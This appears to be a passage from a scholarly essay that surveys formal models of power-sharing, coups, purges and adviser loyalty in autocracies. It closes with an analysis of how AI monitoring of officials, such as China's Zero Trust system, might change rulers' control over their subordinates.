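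Such bodies are common in dictatorships. According to Boix and Svolik, whose data start in 1950, the share of dictatorships with a legislature fell below 60% only in the mid-1970s. Between 80% and 90% had at least one political party from 1950 to 1990. But many of these parties and legislatures may have been decorative, so their number is weak evidence that they constrained anyone.

Boix and Svolik therefore test whether legislatures disappear when power shifts towards the ruler. They use two substitutes for λ, which nobody can measure directly across dozens of countries: the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War. A ruler who can live off a single export such as oil needs less cooperation from others, and many rulers lost a foreign patron when the Cold War ended. Both were related to the existence of legislatures in the direction the model predicts.

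The end of the Cold War is a weak test, though. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell 2023) reports that the average share of authoritarian regimes with a legislature rose from 78% in 1945–1989 to 92% afterwards. Rulers may have conceded legislatures because their allies had grown stronger. But *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) points out that foreign donors had also begun to demand democratic institutions, and many governments held multiparty elections to get the donors' money.

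Boix and Svolik also find that leaders with such institutions stay in office longer, and that economic downturns endanger them less. Longer tenure alone could have another explanation, because perhaps only rulers who are already secure allow a legislature. The result on downturns is better evidence for the argument about information, because allies who can see that a recession has emptied the treasury have less reason to suspect the ruler of stealing from them.

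### Parties that control promotion

Magaloni focuses on allies who have done nothing to prepare for a betrayal. In her model, a potential rival first decides whether to build a conspiracy, for example by arming followers or cultivating officers. The ruler then decides whether to pay him, and finally the rival decides whether to rebel.

In an invented example, the presidency is worth 100. Building a conspiracy costs the rival 5 and gives him control of something worth 20, such as a region's taxes, even if he never rebels. A rebellion costs another 10 and succeeds half the time. Once he has an organisation, the rival can expect 15 plus whatever the ruler has paid him if he stays quiet, or 35 plus the same payment if he rebels. He rebels whether or not he has been paid, so paying him would waste the ruler's money. If the rival never builds an organisation, he is harmless, and the ruler has no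 reason to pay him either. The rival therefore gets nothing by staying loyal, compared with an expected 35 from conspiring and rebelling.

Magaloni makes this argument against selectorate theory, among others, because rulers in that theory buy support with payments "on the spot". The criticism is partly unfair because, as the bidding contest showed, supporters in selectorate theory stay for the income they expect over years, and a single payment would not keep them. Meng and colleagues identify the weakness more exactly when they argue that being in the coalition this year gives a supporter no leverage to stop the ruler from dropping him next year. They therefore class these payments as a transfer of spoils, and reserve the term power-sharing for deals that also leave the ruler worse off if he backs out.

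Magaloni's solution is a party that controls appointments. Suppose the rival can expect about 35 from conspiring, while a party career, with a seat in the assembly now and a governorship later, is worth 60 to him in today's terms. He stays loyal if he thinks his chance of getting that career is better than 58%. If the ruler hands out every post himself and the rival puts his chances at 30%, the rival conspires. The ruler can raise the odds by letting the party choose, provided that it really controls the posts and its members expect it to outlast him. The ruler can still purge people, but each purge lowers everyone else's estimate of their own chances.

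Mexico is her clearest case. In 1929 President Plutarco Elías Calles persuaded the other surviving warlords of the revolution to join a common party by ruling out re-election, including his own. The party, later known as the PRI, replaced the president every six years and stayed in power for about seventy years. Ambitious politicians could wait their turn instead of resorting to assassination, which had been a common way to settle successions.

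The PRI also let opposition parties compete. Magaloni argues that multiparty elections strengthen the party's leading figures against the ruler, because anyone he cheats can leave and run against him, whereas in a one-party state that person would have to plot a coup. The ruler therefore has to offer his colleagues more to prevent a split, and he needs large majorities to convince them that leaving would be pointless. This may explain why some autocrats spend heavily on elections they are almost certain to win.

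The survival record broadly supports Magaloni. Between 1950 and 2000, half of all military regimes ended within five years, and fewer than one in ten lasted more than ten. About 95% of single-party regimes and 75% of regimes with a dominant party and legal opposition lasted more than ten years. However, the gap is narrower in Magaloni's own year-by-year figures. In an average year, 89.6% of military regimes and 95.0% of single-party regimes stayed as they were. If those rates held constant, about 33% of military and 60% of single-party regimes would last ten years. Party regimes do better on both calculations, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

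It is also uncertain how many parties could make the promise Magaloni describes. Meng (2019), in *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes*, examined dictatorships from 1946 to 2008 and found that most ruling parties did not survive their founding leader's death or departure. Many of the failures were in countries other scholars had classified as single-party regimes. A young official gains little from a promise of promotion in fifteen years if the party will probably collapse when the president dies.

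Part of the difference may lie in where parties come from. *The Autocratic Ruling Parties Dataset*, which covers the world from 1940 to 2015, confirms that ruling parties stabilise autocracies, but also shows that sitting dictators did not create most of them. Meng and colleagues argue that a party that existed before it took power has its own base of support and can resist the leader, whereas one that a president founds in office is usually his personal instrument. If so, a ruler can't easily solve his credibility problem by setting up a party when he needs one. Magaloni says that her account explains what parties do for a dictatorship but does not address their origins.

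### Whether expectations can be enough

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, also concludes that rulers benefit from councils, but for a different reason. In his model, a leader needs captains to fight for him whenever a challenger appears, but can govern without them between challenges. After a victory, he is tempted not to pay them. If he deals with each captain separately and none learns how he treats the others, he can cheat one and lose only that captain's support.

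The captains do better if they meet regularly at a court, in the old sense of a gathering of lords around a prince. There they can share what they know, and one captain's absence may be enough to make the others suspect that something is wrong. Myerson shows that a collapse of trust can sustain itself. If captains expect no pay, they won't fight, and a leader who expects no support has no reason to pay them. At a court, cheating one captain can cause this collapse among all of them.

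In Myerson's example, the ruler collects 90 a year and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Fighting costs each captain 5. When every rival can field 30 captains, the ruler also wants 30 and has to pay each of them 2.5 a year, which totals 75, or five-sixths of his revenue. If he pays faithfully, his expected income is worth 100 in today's terms. If he pays nobody, he can keep the whole 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360.

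A threat to desert the leader at the next battle is therefore too weak to stop him from cheating. Captains can foresee this, so none joins him. He can recruit his 30 captains only if the court can depose him at once, so that he would be left with nothing if he cheated. In this model, a leader competing for power gains by giving his supporters the means to remove him.

Which acts the court will punish depends on what its members expect of one another. Myerson calls these expectations the leader's personal constitution. A ruler may be able to rob people his courtiers regard as outsiders. But if he has always professed respect for a written constitution, his supporters may see a breach of it as a sign that he will cheat them next, and they may desert him. The written constitution then constrains him even though no judge could enforce it.

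Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations decide whether anyone rebels when the stakes are so high. In their model, rebellion depends on what they call political facts, such as how much power each side holds and how much the ruler pays. That conclusion relies on each ally having separate, private information. If council members instead learn together how weak the ruler has become, and this shared information is accurate enough, general rebellion and general loyalty can both become self-fulfilling again, as they were when everyone knew kₜ. The expectations Myerson describes can therefore matter more in a well-informed council than Boix and Svolik allow.

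The two accounts also differ about how a ruler can escape his allies' control. For Boix and Svolik, he has to gain power relative to them. In Myerson's model, he only has to prevent them from communicating, even if they keep all their soldiers. Myerson describes Stalin as a tyrant who spread so much suspicion that nobody could organise against him. But he treats such tyrannies as exceptions, possible only because early supporters misjudged the leader. Stalin's case, one of the most important examples of a ruler destroying his own allies, therefore falls largely outside Myerson's theory, while Boix and Svolik can explain it as the result of a shift in power.

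### Enforcement that can turn into a coup

If power matters as much as Boix and Svolik think, a council with no power of its own should not restrain a ruler. Meng (2019) argues in *Accessing the state* that institutions constrain autocrats only when they give elites real access to the state, such as appointments to key positions. In her model, a leader decides at the start of her rule whether to accept binding constraints. Accepting them shifts future power towards the elites, who can then defend what they were promised. Meng later applied the argument to constitutional term limits, succession rules and the sharing of cabinet posts.

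By this standard, much of what rulers give away is not power. Meng and colleagues give the example of Saudi Arabia's well-paid public-sector jobs, which provide citizens with an income but no leverage over the king. They contrast this with appointing a separate defence minister, who manages the armed forces and deals directly with their commanders, and so can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to take back the minister's privileges.

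Where institutions are weak, written guarantees are a poor substitute for a threat of rebellion. The rulers who most need to make a credible promise are the least able to, because they can pack a court or cancel an election with few consequences. After the change of regime in Sudan in 2019, the military promised elections within 39 months. Meng and colleagues cite this promise as one that lacked credibility because nothing constrained the officers who made it.

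Allies with their own armed force can enforce a bargain without institutions, but they can also use that force to break it. Iraqi governments repeatedly agreed to autonomy for the Kurds in the north, whose Peshmerga militia made the agreements risky to violate. When the central government was weak after the wars of 1991 and 2003, the militia and administration the Kurds already had helped them gain de facto independence. Designated successors pose a similar danger. Naming an heir can prevent a fight over the succession, but it also gives the heir his own followers, and he may try to overthrow the ruler first if he suspects that the ruler will choose someone else.

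Meng and colleagues therefore expect a ruler to share power only if his allies could punish him for refusing and would not use their new position to overthrow him. He must also prefer the bargain to the risk of ruling without it. The worked example includes the same danger of overthrow, since a ruler who keeps every promise falls in 60% of periods when λ is 0.2 but in 45% when it is 0.5. He therefore has a reason to take power from his allies even if he intends to keep his promises to them.

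## Power grabs, purges and coups: how the balance inside a regime shifts

A ruler who wants more power has to take it while his allies can still remove him. They will probably stop him if he seizes it all at once, but if he takes it gradually, each step may look too small to justify a coup, and the allies may be too weak to act by the time the pattern is clear. Svolik (2009) modelled this process in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* and developed the model further in his 2012 book.

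### Small steps and half-hidden evidence

In Svolik's account, the ruler can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, for example by giving a cousin command of a garrison or moving the secret police into his own office. The allies see only part of what he does, so they may not know whether the cousin was appointed to guard against them or because he is a good officer. They must still decide whether to stage a coup, which could fail. If they do nothing and the ruler was grabbing power, he is stronger the next time they face the choice.

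In a contested autocracy, the ruler's allies can still rebel. It becomes an established autocracy once the ruler is so strong that his allies would rather submit than attempt a coup, even if they are certain he is robbing them.

An invented example shows how a regime can move from one condition to the other without anyone acting. The allies' position starts out worth 60 to them. The ruler can take up to four steps, and each one lowers that value by 10 and a coup's chance of success by four percentage points. A successful coup brings in a new ruler who restores the original bargain, worth 60. If a coup fails, the allies lose everything they had and a further 20.

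| Steps taken | Allies' position if the ruler stops here | Chance that a coup succeeds | Value of a coup | How sure allies must be that he will take all four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60% | 28.0 | 80% |
| 1 | 50 | 56% | 24.8 | 84% |
| 2 | 40 | 52% | 21.6 | 92% |
| 3 | 30 | 48% | 18.4 | no coup pays |
| 4 | 20 | 44% | 15.2 | no coup pays |

Allies who assume that each step is the last never rebel, because in every row their position is worth more than a coup. Allies who know that the ruler will take all four steps compare a coup with the 20 they will have at the end. A coup is worth more than that until the third step, when its value falls to 18.4 and they submit. The third step therefore turns a contested autocracy into an established one, although it takes no more from the allies than the first two did.

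The last column shows how certain the allies must be before they attempt a coup, if they have to decide now or never. The required certainty rises with each step because a coup becomes riskier and the allies have less left to save. Allies who can wait for better evidence will want to be even more certain. For them to act, the evidence against the ruler has to build up faster than the required certainty rises, and a careful ruler can prevent that by hiding what he does.

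Hidden steps toward a power grab can also hurt the ruler, because allies who act when they are 85% sure he is planning one will sometimes overthrow a ruler who isn't. A council that lets them check on him reduces this danger, just as it prevents needless rebellions over missing money.

The example assumes, in the plotters' favor, that the new ruler will keep the bargain. If they expect him to take the same four steps, a successful coup is worth only 20 to them, and an attempt is worth just 4 even at the start. Allies therefore have little reason to replace the ruler unless they can restrain his successor.

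*And Then There Was One!* (Svolik 2012) describes how Stalin, Svolik's main historical case, rose from a minor associate of more prominent revolutionaries, gradually defeated his rivals in the Soviet leadership, and then brought the main institutions under his personal authority. The chapter opens with Machiavelli's distinction between a prince whose ministers are his servants and one who governs with barons, who owe their rank to old bloodlines. Stalin started with colleagues who were closer to barons, since they had their own reputations from the revolution, and ended up governing through servants.

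### What the record of exits can show

Most of the forced exits Svolik counts were insiders' coups, but his count leaves out rulers who left peacefully. Gehlbach and colleagues use the same data to describe all changes of leader. About two-thirds broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence. If the 316 irregular exits are about two-thirds of the total, there were some 475 changes of leader. Insiders' coups account for a little over 40% of them, so most autocrats who leave office do so in some other way.

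The median ruler in Svolik's data lasted about three and a half years, while some stayed in power for almost fifty. The risk of a coup falls with time in office, as his theory predicts, because most long-lasting rulers have by then become established and their allies no longer threaten them.

But the risk of a coup among rulers still in office would fall over time even if no ruler ever gained power. Suppose that each year 12% of contested rulers fall to a coup and another 6% become established, after which they are safe. Now suppose instead that a third of all rulers are safe from their first day, perhaps because they are more skilful or inherited a loyal army, while the rest face an 18% risk every year. In both cases, the risk of a coup for rulers still in office is 12% in the first year, 7.7% in the sixth, 3.9% in the eleventh and 0.7% in the twenty-first. We therefore cannot tell which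 case is true from figures on how long rulers last.

Better evidence would follow the same ruler over time and measure his power directly. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, a study of autocracies between 1950 and 2019, comes close. It compares periods in a single ruler's tenure when influential former leaders were more present with periods when they were less present, so a ruler's lasting personal qualities can't explain the difference. Rulers found it harder to consolidate power when these former leaders were around. The effect was strongest on rulers' ability to appoint and dismiss senior officers and civilian officials on their own. This supports Svolik's premise that a ruler's power depends on who can stop him, though the study measures how far rulers consolidated power, not how often they fell.

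China after Mao Zedong fits the same pattern. In the three leadership transitions since his death, established figures with long experience and their own networks of loyal subordinates could restrain a new leader, according to work by Leber and colleagues described in PRI (2022). They stress that an old guard often needs trust and coordination to use its influence. The power-sharing arrangement that took shape after Mao lasted more than three decades but has since weakened, and Egorov and Sonin note that China has removed the restrictions on its paramount leader's power.

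The cases of Mao and Stalin suggest that an established autocrat can't simply pass his position to a successor. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk, whom Svolik quotes, divides Soviet history into oligarchy and dictatorship, and finds dictatorship only under Stalin. Stalin's successors had to build their own power among colleagues who could remove them, as Khrushchev's colleagues removed him.

It can also be hard to know whether a living ruler is established. Robert Mugabe had governed Zimbabwe for 37 years when he dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, in November 2017. Little more than a week later the army took control of the capital, and before the end of the month Mnangagwa was president. The theory would explain every outcome if observers could decide afterwards that Mugabe's rule had been contested all along, so they need signs they can check beforehand, such as whether the ruler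 has already dismissed powerful officers without consequences. By that test Mugabe probably looked established before November 2017.

### Allies who fear being next

Svolik treats the allies mostly as a group facing the ruler. But allies can also turn on each other, and purging a dangerous colleague may leave the survivors vulnerable. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this problem in a 2008 model, which Gehlbach and colleagues summarise.

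Each member of a regime has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows. Any group with more power than the remaining members combined can expel them. The survivors can then do the same to one another, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. When the expulsions stop, those left divide the benefits of rule in proportion to their power. A coalition is stable if it contains no smaller stable group with the power and the wish to expel the others.

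In a coalition of three members, A, B and C, with power 3, 4 and 5, expelling someone takes more than 6, half the total. Any two members can therefore expel the third. If A and B expelled C, A's share of power would briefly rise from 25% to 43%, but B would then have 4 against A's 3 and would expel A. A foresees this and refuses. The other two pairs fail for the same reason, because the weaker member of each would be expelled next. The coalition stays intact because its members distrust one another.

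This coalition is larger than it needs to be, since any two members have enough power to rule. In selectorate theory, supporters may welcome a purge of their colleagues because each survivor's payment rises and survivors can expect to keep their places with the current ruler. In this model, supporters resist a purge because they keep their places only as long as nobody has the power to remove them, and the purged colleague helped protect them.

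If C's power grows to 6.5, it is still less than A and B's combined 7, so all three remain, but C's share of the benefits rises from 42% to 48%. Just below 7, the share is almost 50%. Once C's power passes 7, C can expel both of the others and take everything. The coalition goes from three members to one without ever having two, and C's share doubles at once. Power can therefore shift a great deal over a long period in which nobody loses his post, and counting the members of the ruling group would not reveal the shift until C expelled the others.

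Adding a fourth member, D, with a power of 10 to the original 3, 4 and 5 shows why the strongest person is not always safe. D could overpower any two of the others, so any three-member group that included D would end with D alone. The other three expel D because their combined power of 12 is enough to do so and they know that their group would be stable afterwards.

Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that something like this happened to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief whose colleagues eliminated him after Stalin's death in 1953. The model gives a different result for the period when Stalin was alive. If a fifth member with a power of 20 represents Stalin, the other four have a combined power of 22 and could remove him. But D, who represents Beria, would then face A, B and C without Stalin's protection, so D refuses and all five stay. In the model, Beria therefore had good reason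 to keep Stalin in power, even though he could have removed him by joining the other three.

The model's precise predictions depend on everyone knowing exactly how much power each member has. If A, B and C have power 3, 4 and 5, a small error changes nothing, but when C's power is close to 7, it decides whether A and B survive. Members of a real junta would also worry about chance, since the stronger side sometimes loses, so the general result is more believable than any particular threshold. Egorov and Sonin, drawing on work by Newson and Trebbi, report that many autocracies are more like a balance between factions that can't defeat one another than a winner-takes-all contest.

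### When sharing power arms a rival

A ruler can try to placate people who threaten him by giving them a place in the government, but the power that lets them enforce the bargain can also help them overthrow him. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argues that most theories of power-sharing have overlooked this risk, and that it can prevent a deal that both sides would otherwise prefer to fighting.

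Suppose a regime is worth 100 in total and a fight would destroy 20 of it. An excluded group has a 40% chance of winning a revolt, so a revolt has an expected value of 32 for the group and 48 for the ruler. If the group takes 40 and the ruler keeps 60, both do better than by fighting. But the ruler could break a promise of 40 as soon as the danger passes, so the group wants the defence ministry instead.

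Suppose the ministry raises the group's chance of overthrowing the ruler to 70%. An attack would then be worth 56 to the group, so the ruler would have to give it at least 56 to keep the peace, leaving himself at most 44. He does better by refusing to share power and facing the revolt. If the ministry raised the group's chance only to 50%, he could keep the peace by giving it 40, and he would agree. In this example he shares power only if the group's chance stays below 65%. The group can't reassure him by promising not to use its new strength, because nobody could enforce that promise either.

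In Paine's full model, the ruler and the opposition bargain repeatedly, with no fixed end, and the opposition can threaten a revolt only in some periods. They reach a peaceful deal only if the opposition has a credible threat and is willing to accept the best deal available, and the ruler prefers that deal to a revolt. Even a willing ruler may delay, because an opposition that expects to gain a ministry at the next crisis has a reason to accept a one-off payment now and wait. The ruler may count on the opposition waiting, but sometimes it revolts instead.

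The argument depends on what rulers want. If a ruler cares about staying in office above all else, he should prefer a bad deal that keeps the peace to a 40% risk of losing everything. Many scholars, including Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, assume that rulers think this way. In Paine's model, the ruler values office for what he can get out of it, so he may take the risk.

One such deal failed in Chad. In 1979 an agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties and provided for a joint army. Before the armies merged, the defence minister used his own troops to attack the government, and in 1982 he won. Across Africa, ethnic groups with posts in the central government launch coups more often than groups without them, and their coups succeed more often. This fits the argument, although governments may give posts mainly to groups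 that were already dangerous. Many African leaders keep the defence ministry for themselves or give it only to members of their own party.

Medieval kings had little cash, so they paid their supporters in land. Over time the landholders became a hereditary nobility with their own soldiers, and for centuries the French crown was weaker than its strongest duchies.

A ruler can sometimes avoid the danger by giving people benefits that carry no leverage, such as Saudi Arabia's public-sector jobs. Paine notes that such benefits can even make people more dependent on the state. Some institutions that look like power-sharing also help the ruler. European kings often required nobles to attend court, where the king could watch them and keep them from organising rebellions in their regions. In Myerson's model, however, the court lets a ruler's captains share information and act together against him.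 Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the nobles bring their soldiers and can talk privately.

However, Paine finds that when the ruler has many chances to break his word, having the power to defend a deal can persuade an opposition to accept it, as long as that power doesn't make an attack too attractive or require the ruler to give up too much. The Chadian agreement didn't meet these conditions, and in other countries there may be no agreement that could.

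### Striking before it is too late

Allies who expect to become weaker have a reason to act early. In the table above, a coup at the start is worth 28 to the allies, far less than the 60 they already have, so they would never attempt one if they thought the balance would last. They attempt it because they expect to be left with 20 otherwise. Since that loss hasn't happened yet, outsiders may see a sudden attack on a ruler who has so far treated his allies well.

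The three-member example shows the same pressure more clearly. Suppose C has 6.5 and everyone expects C to pass 7 next year. If A and B wait, C will expel them both. If they strike now, they can win, but B will then expel A. B gains by striking but A loses either way, so the outcome depends on whether B can protect A, for example by arranging a safe exile with money already abroad. The 2008 model holds power constant, so it does not predict what A will do.

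Autocrats can become established partly because their allies often don't see a power grab coming and so don't stage a coup to stop it. A ruler can hide how many informers he has in the barracks, but not the dismissal of an army chief. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga 2013) argues that eliminating strong rivals is therefore dangerous, because the purge may provoke the coup it was meant to prevent, and that rulers purge when the elite's ability to stage a coup is temporarily low. If so, the timing of a purge may reflect the victims' weakness more than anything they did.

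Plotters also have to act together, and each has a reason to leave the risk to the others, especially when many people could act. Ten strong generals may therefore be easier to outmanoeuvre than three weaker ones. In the table, the initial 60% chance of success assumes that enough allies join to pass the rebellion threshold. If distrust lowers that chance to 48%, a coup isn't worth attempting even for allies who are certain that the ruler will take all four steps.

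*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups and on leaders who extend their own power, finds that the expected chance of success strongly affects how often people attempt a coup. It estimates attempts and successes together, because the coups that happen are mostly the ones that looked likely to succeed. The finding fits the idea that a ruler becomes safer as his allies' chances of a successful coup decline. It is weaker evidence on whether allies act early because they expect their chances to decline further.

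The ruler can also pay his allies in instalments to accept the loss. In the table, they need an extra 8 to make submission as good as a coup. If he promises it all for later, he has no reason to pay once he is established. If he pays it all at the start, the allies can take the money and stage the coup anyway. Instead, he can give them 3.2 for letting the first step pass, 3.2 for the second and 1.6 for the third, with nothing extra needed after that. Each payment falls due while they can still punish him for withholding it.

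Instalments work only if power shifts slowly. If the ruler could take all four steps overnight, he would have to rely on a promise that his allies have no reason to believe, and they would be more likely to strike first. Paine notes a similar finding in research on war, that a country growing stronger can slow its own rise so that its declining rival doesn't attack. A ruler who expects a sudden gain in power, from an oil discovery or a new technology, may do better to let it arrive gradually. But he can do that only if he controls the pace and his allies believe he has no more power than they can see.

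## Loyalty, competence and the monitoring of officials

A ruler needs a capable security chief to tell him which plots are serious. But a chief who is good at judging plots can also work out when the ruler is about to lose, and change sides in time.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) models the trade-off between loyalty and competence in a ruler's advisers. Gehlbach describes it as the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. Competent advisers in the model betray the ruler more readily only because they are better at judging when betrayal will succeed, and no adviser is loyal or disloyal by character.

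### How a good adviser becomes a dangerous one

Egorov and Sonin give a simplified version of the model in their 2026 survey. A threat to the ruler is either serious or empty, and he depends on an adviser to tell him which. He wastes money if he mobilises against an empty threat and loses power if he ignores a serious one. Every adviser notices the serious threats, but less able advisers also raise many false alarms.

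The challengers offer the adviser a bribe, b, to betray the ruler. An adviser who recognises that the threat is empty refuses, because the challengers would lose. An adviser who thinks the threat is serious may be wrong. If he takes the bribe and is right, he keeps the money, and the ruler, having lost power, cannot punish him. If he is wrong, the ruler survives and imposes a punishment of size c.

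Let v be the chance that a threat is serious, and let q be the adviser's competence, meaning the chance that he recognises an empty threat as empty. An adviser who believes a threat is serious betrays the ruler if

b > c(1 − q)(1 − v) / v.

The right-hand side shrinks as q rises, so more competent advisers accept smaller bribes. An adviser who never makes a mistake has a q of 1 and will betray the ruler for any bribe. Harsher punishments don't deter him, because he betrays the ruler only when he is certain to escape them.

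In an invented example, an adviser would lose 10 if punished for betrayal, the challengers' offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30, and one threat in five is serious. An able adviser recognises 80% of empty threats and a dull one recognises 20%. Out of 100 threats, the able adviser believes 36 are serious, made up of the 20 that are and 16 empty ones. When he believes a threat, betrayal is more likely to succeed than to fail, so a bribe of 8 is enough to tempt him. The dull adviser believes 84 are serious, made up of the same 20 and 64 empty ones. He would probably be joining a losing side, so he would want 32, which is more than the challengers can pay.

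| Share of threats that are serious | Bribe that tempts the able adviser | Bribe that tempts the dull adviser | Risk that a threat topples the ruler, able adviser | Risk that a threat topples the ruler, dull adviser | Ruler prefers the dull adviser if losing office costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 | 152 | 0% | 0% | never prefers him |
| 20% | 8 | 32 | 15% | 0% | 5 mobilisations |
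| 50% | 2 | 8 | 47% | 37% | 2 mobilisations |

The last column compares the risk of losing office with the cost of mobilising. When one threat in five is serious, a ruler mobilises 84% of the time with a dull adviser but only about 10% with an able one, partly because the able adviser often takes a bribe to keep quiet. The dull adviser is still the better choice if losing office is more than about five times as bad as paying for a mobilisation, and most dictators would probably think it is.

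A secure ruler can have an adviser who is both able and loyal, because joining a plot is rarely worth the risk. As serious threats become more common, rulers have more reason to choose a mediocre adviser, but doing so protects them less. When half of all threats are serious, even a mediocre adviser betrays the ruler most of the time.

Egorov and Sonin contrast this with contracts that a third party can enforce, such as a court in a democracy. They also suggest that propaganda can help a ruler hire more competent people, because betraying him seems riskier when he looks stronger.

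One of the model's inventors called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), and warned that such models are often impractical for precise forecasts. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) offers a rival explanation of why able subordinates are dangerous. In Zakharov's model, each subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and the emphasis is on what he could do if he no longer worked for the ruler. An able finance minister can expect a job under the next government, so he has less reason to make sacrifices for this one. If this is the main reason able subordinates are dangerous, catching plotters won't solve the problem, because the minister can endanger the ruler simply by doing nothing when the ruler is in trouble.

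### Evidence from appointments and purges

Appointments to the Chinese army offer one of the more direct tests of the prediction that rulers give up competence when they feel threatened from within. Mattingly used a database of 12,000 appointments to the People's Liberation Army to study what happens when a regime's main worry changes from foreign enemies to domestic ones. Egorov and Sonin report that the balance then shifted from officers with combat experience to politically loyal ones, which fits the prediction. Because the study follows one army over time, differences between countries can't explain the result.

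But the study doesn't show why rulers fear experienced officers. A veteran commander may be better at judging a coup's chances, as the model assumes, or he may have soldiers who would follow him into one, or both. A nervous ruler would pass him over for either reason.

Bai and Zhou found that the most competent members of the elite lost their posts to mediocre people in the purges of the Cultural Revolution (1966 to 1976). Shih calls Mao's appointments in his last years a "coalition of the weak". But the Cultural Revolution also attacked experts and intellectuals on ideological grounds, so fear of betrayal was probably not the only reason able people lost their jobs.

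Findings on China after Mao differ. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim conclude that the Communist Party avoided the trade-off between loyalty and competence by rotating officials between jobs and promoting them from within. Shih, Adolph and Liu find that nepotism strongly influenced promotions at the highest level. Both could be right if the party rewards ability lower down and loyalty near the top, where betrayal would do the most damage.

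Egorov and Sonin also cite a study of more than 1,400 world leaders between 1848 and 2004, which found that autocracies choose less educated leaders than democracies do. The study covers rulers themselves, so it is only weak evidence about the people they appoint.

Rulers who surround themselves with loyal but mediocre advisers may be poorly informed. Hosni Mubarak of Egypt seemed unaware of his own unpopularity the day before he lost power in February 2011. When Vladimir Putin ordered the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he apparently relied on poor intelligence about Ukraine's strength and his own army's readiness. Egorov and Sonin present both as examples of the trade-off between loyalty and competence, but able advisers also misjudge wars and uprisings.

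### What monitoring would change

Gunitsky argues that AI could let a ruler employ able people without fearing them. In an academic paper separate from the *Foreign Affairs* essay he wrote with Schneier, he names two methods, "agency alignment via monitoring" and "agency alignment via substitution". "Agency" here refers to the problem that people who work for someone else also have their own interests.

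In the model of the ruler and his adviser, monitoring would let the ruler catch a traitor before the plot succeeds. Suppose one threat in five is serious and software has a 50% chance of exposing the able adviser's deal in time. The bribe he would need to betray the ruler then rises from 8 to 26, and the ruler's risk of falling drops from 15% to just over 1%. Even an adviser who never misjudges a threat, whom no punishment could deter without monitoring, would now need a bribe of at least 10.

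This assumes that the ruler never punishes a loyal adviser by mistake. If the software accused loyal and disloyal advisers equally often, and the ruler punished both equally harshly, the necessary bribe would fall back to 8. Monitoring would then deter nobody, because being loyal would not lower an adviser's risk of punishment. Watching more people therefore helps a ruler only if the system can tell the loyal from the disloyal.

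Rulers could check on officials before AI, but the methods had drawbacks. A free press exposes incompetent and corrupt officials, but the public reads the same stories and may blame the ruler. Egorov and Sonin, in earlier work with Sergei Guriev, found that dictatorships with more oil have less media freedom. They argue that a ruler without oil needs bureaucrats who do their jobs, and so tolerates some reporting on them. A secret service keeps its findings from the public, but the ruler has to share power and money with it. AI could give a ruler some of the information a free press would, without informing the public, although whoever runs the system may expect a share of power and money, as a secret service does.

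Nagawa's *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* applies a similar argument to democracies. Politicians can't perfectly observe what civil servants want or do, which gives civil servants enough freedom to resist abuses of power. Governments now collect more data about their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems, so leaders can find and punish many more officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa draws on cases from democracies and autocracies and argues that the laws protecting officials' autonomy need updating.

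New laws could help where courts are independent, but an autocrat who controls the courts can ignore those laws. His officials then have to rely on how much he needs them and how well they can resist together.

### Zero Trust and the officials it watched

The clearest case of officials resisting together is their response to China's Zero Trust system, which matched government records and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or nepotism. Gunitsky suggests that local governments began to roll it back in 2019 because it "probably worked too well". That is plausible, because local officials who lived partly on embezzled money would want to get rid of a system that could detect it. But officials would have disliked the system just as much if it had accused many honest people. The number of flags alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't show how many accusations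 were true or how many guilty officials the system missed.

Either way, the national leadership could not simply monitor local officials from above, because local governments had enough control over the system to weaken it. AI has improved a lot since 2019, and an agent could now do much of the tedious record matching, but better software doesn't change who controls the databases or can switch the system off.

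The ruler may also not want an anti-corruption system to punish everyone it catches. In selectorate theory, he buys support partly with private goods such as kickbacks, and full enforcement would take those rewards away. He could instead keep the evidence and threaten to use it against officials who turn on him. A district chief might then keep his post and his illegal income but have much more to fear from the ruler. This would give the ruler leverage without a mass purge, as long as he controlled the evidence and the prosecutors.

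### Thieves are easier to find than plotters

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that any predictive system needs a threshold for deciding whom to flag. A low threshold catches innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats. The article describes governments that repeatedly tighten and loosen the threshold, with China as its example. Its subject is the repression of citizens, but a ruler who monitors his officials faces the same choice.

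The choice is much harder when the offence is rare. Suppose a system monitors 50,000 officials, flags 80% of the guilty and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent. If 10,000 of the officials take bribes, it flags 8,000 of them and 400 honest officials, so about 95% of those flagged are guilty. If the same system is used to find 50 plotters, it flags 40 of them and about 500 loyal officials, so only about 7% of those flagged are guilty.

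The ruler could raise the threshold until only one loyal official in a thousand is flagged. If the system then catches 40% of the plotters, it flags 20 plotters and about 50 loyal officials, and misses 30 plotters. Zero Trust looked for embezzlement and nepotism, so even if it was highly accurate, that would be weak evidence that similar software could find disloyalty.

Investigators can check flagged officials before anyone punishes them, and 540 names are far easier to investigate than 50,000. But proof of a conspiracy is harder to find than proof of theft, which usually leaves a trail of payments, property or unexplained spending. A general who has privately decided to stand aside during the next crisis hasn't yet done anything for investigators to find. The ruler may also act without waiting for proof, so a loyal general who learns that he is on the list has a reason to join a plot.

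### Officials who supply the data

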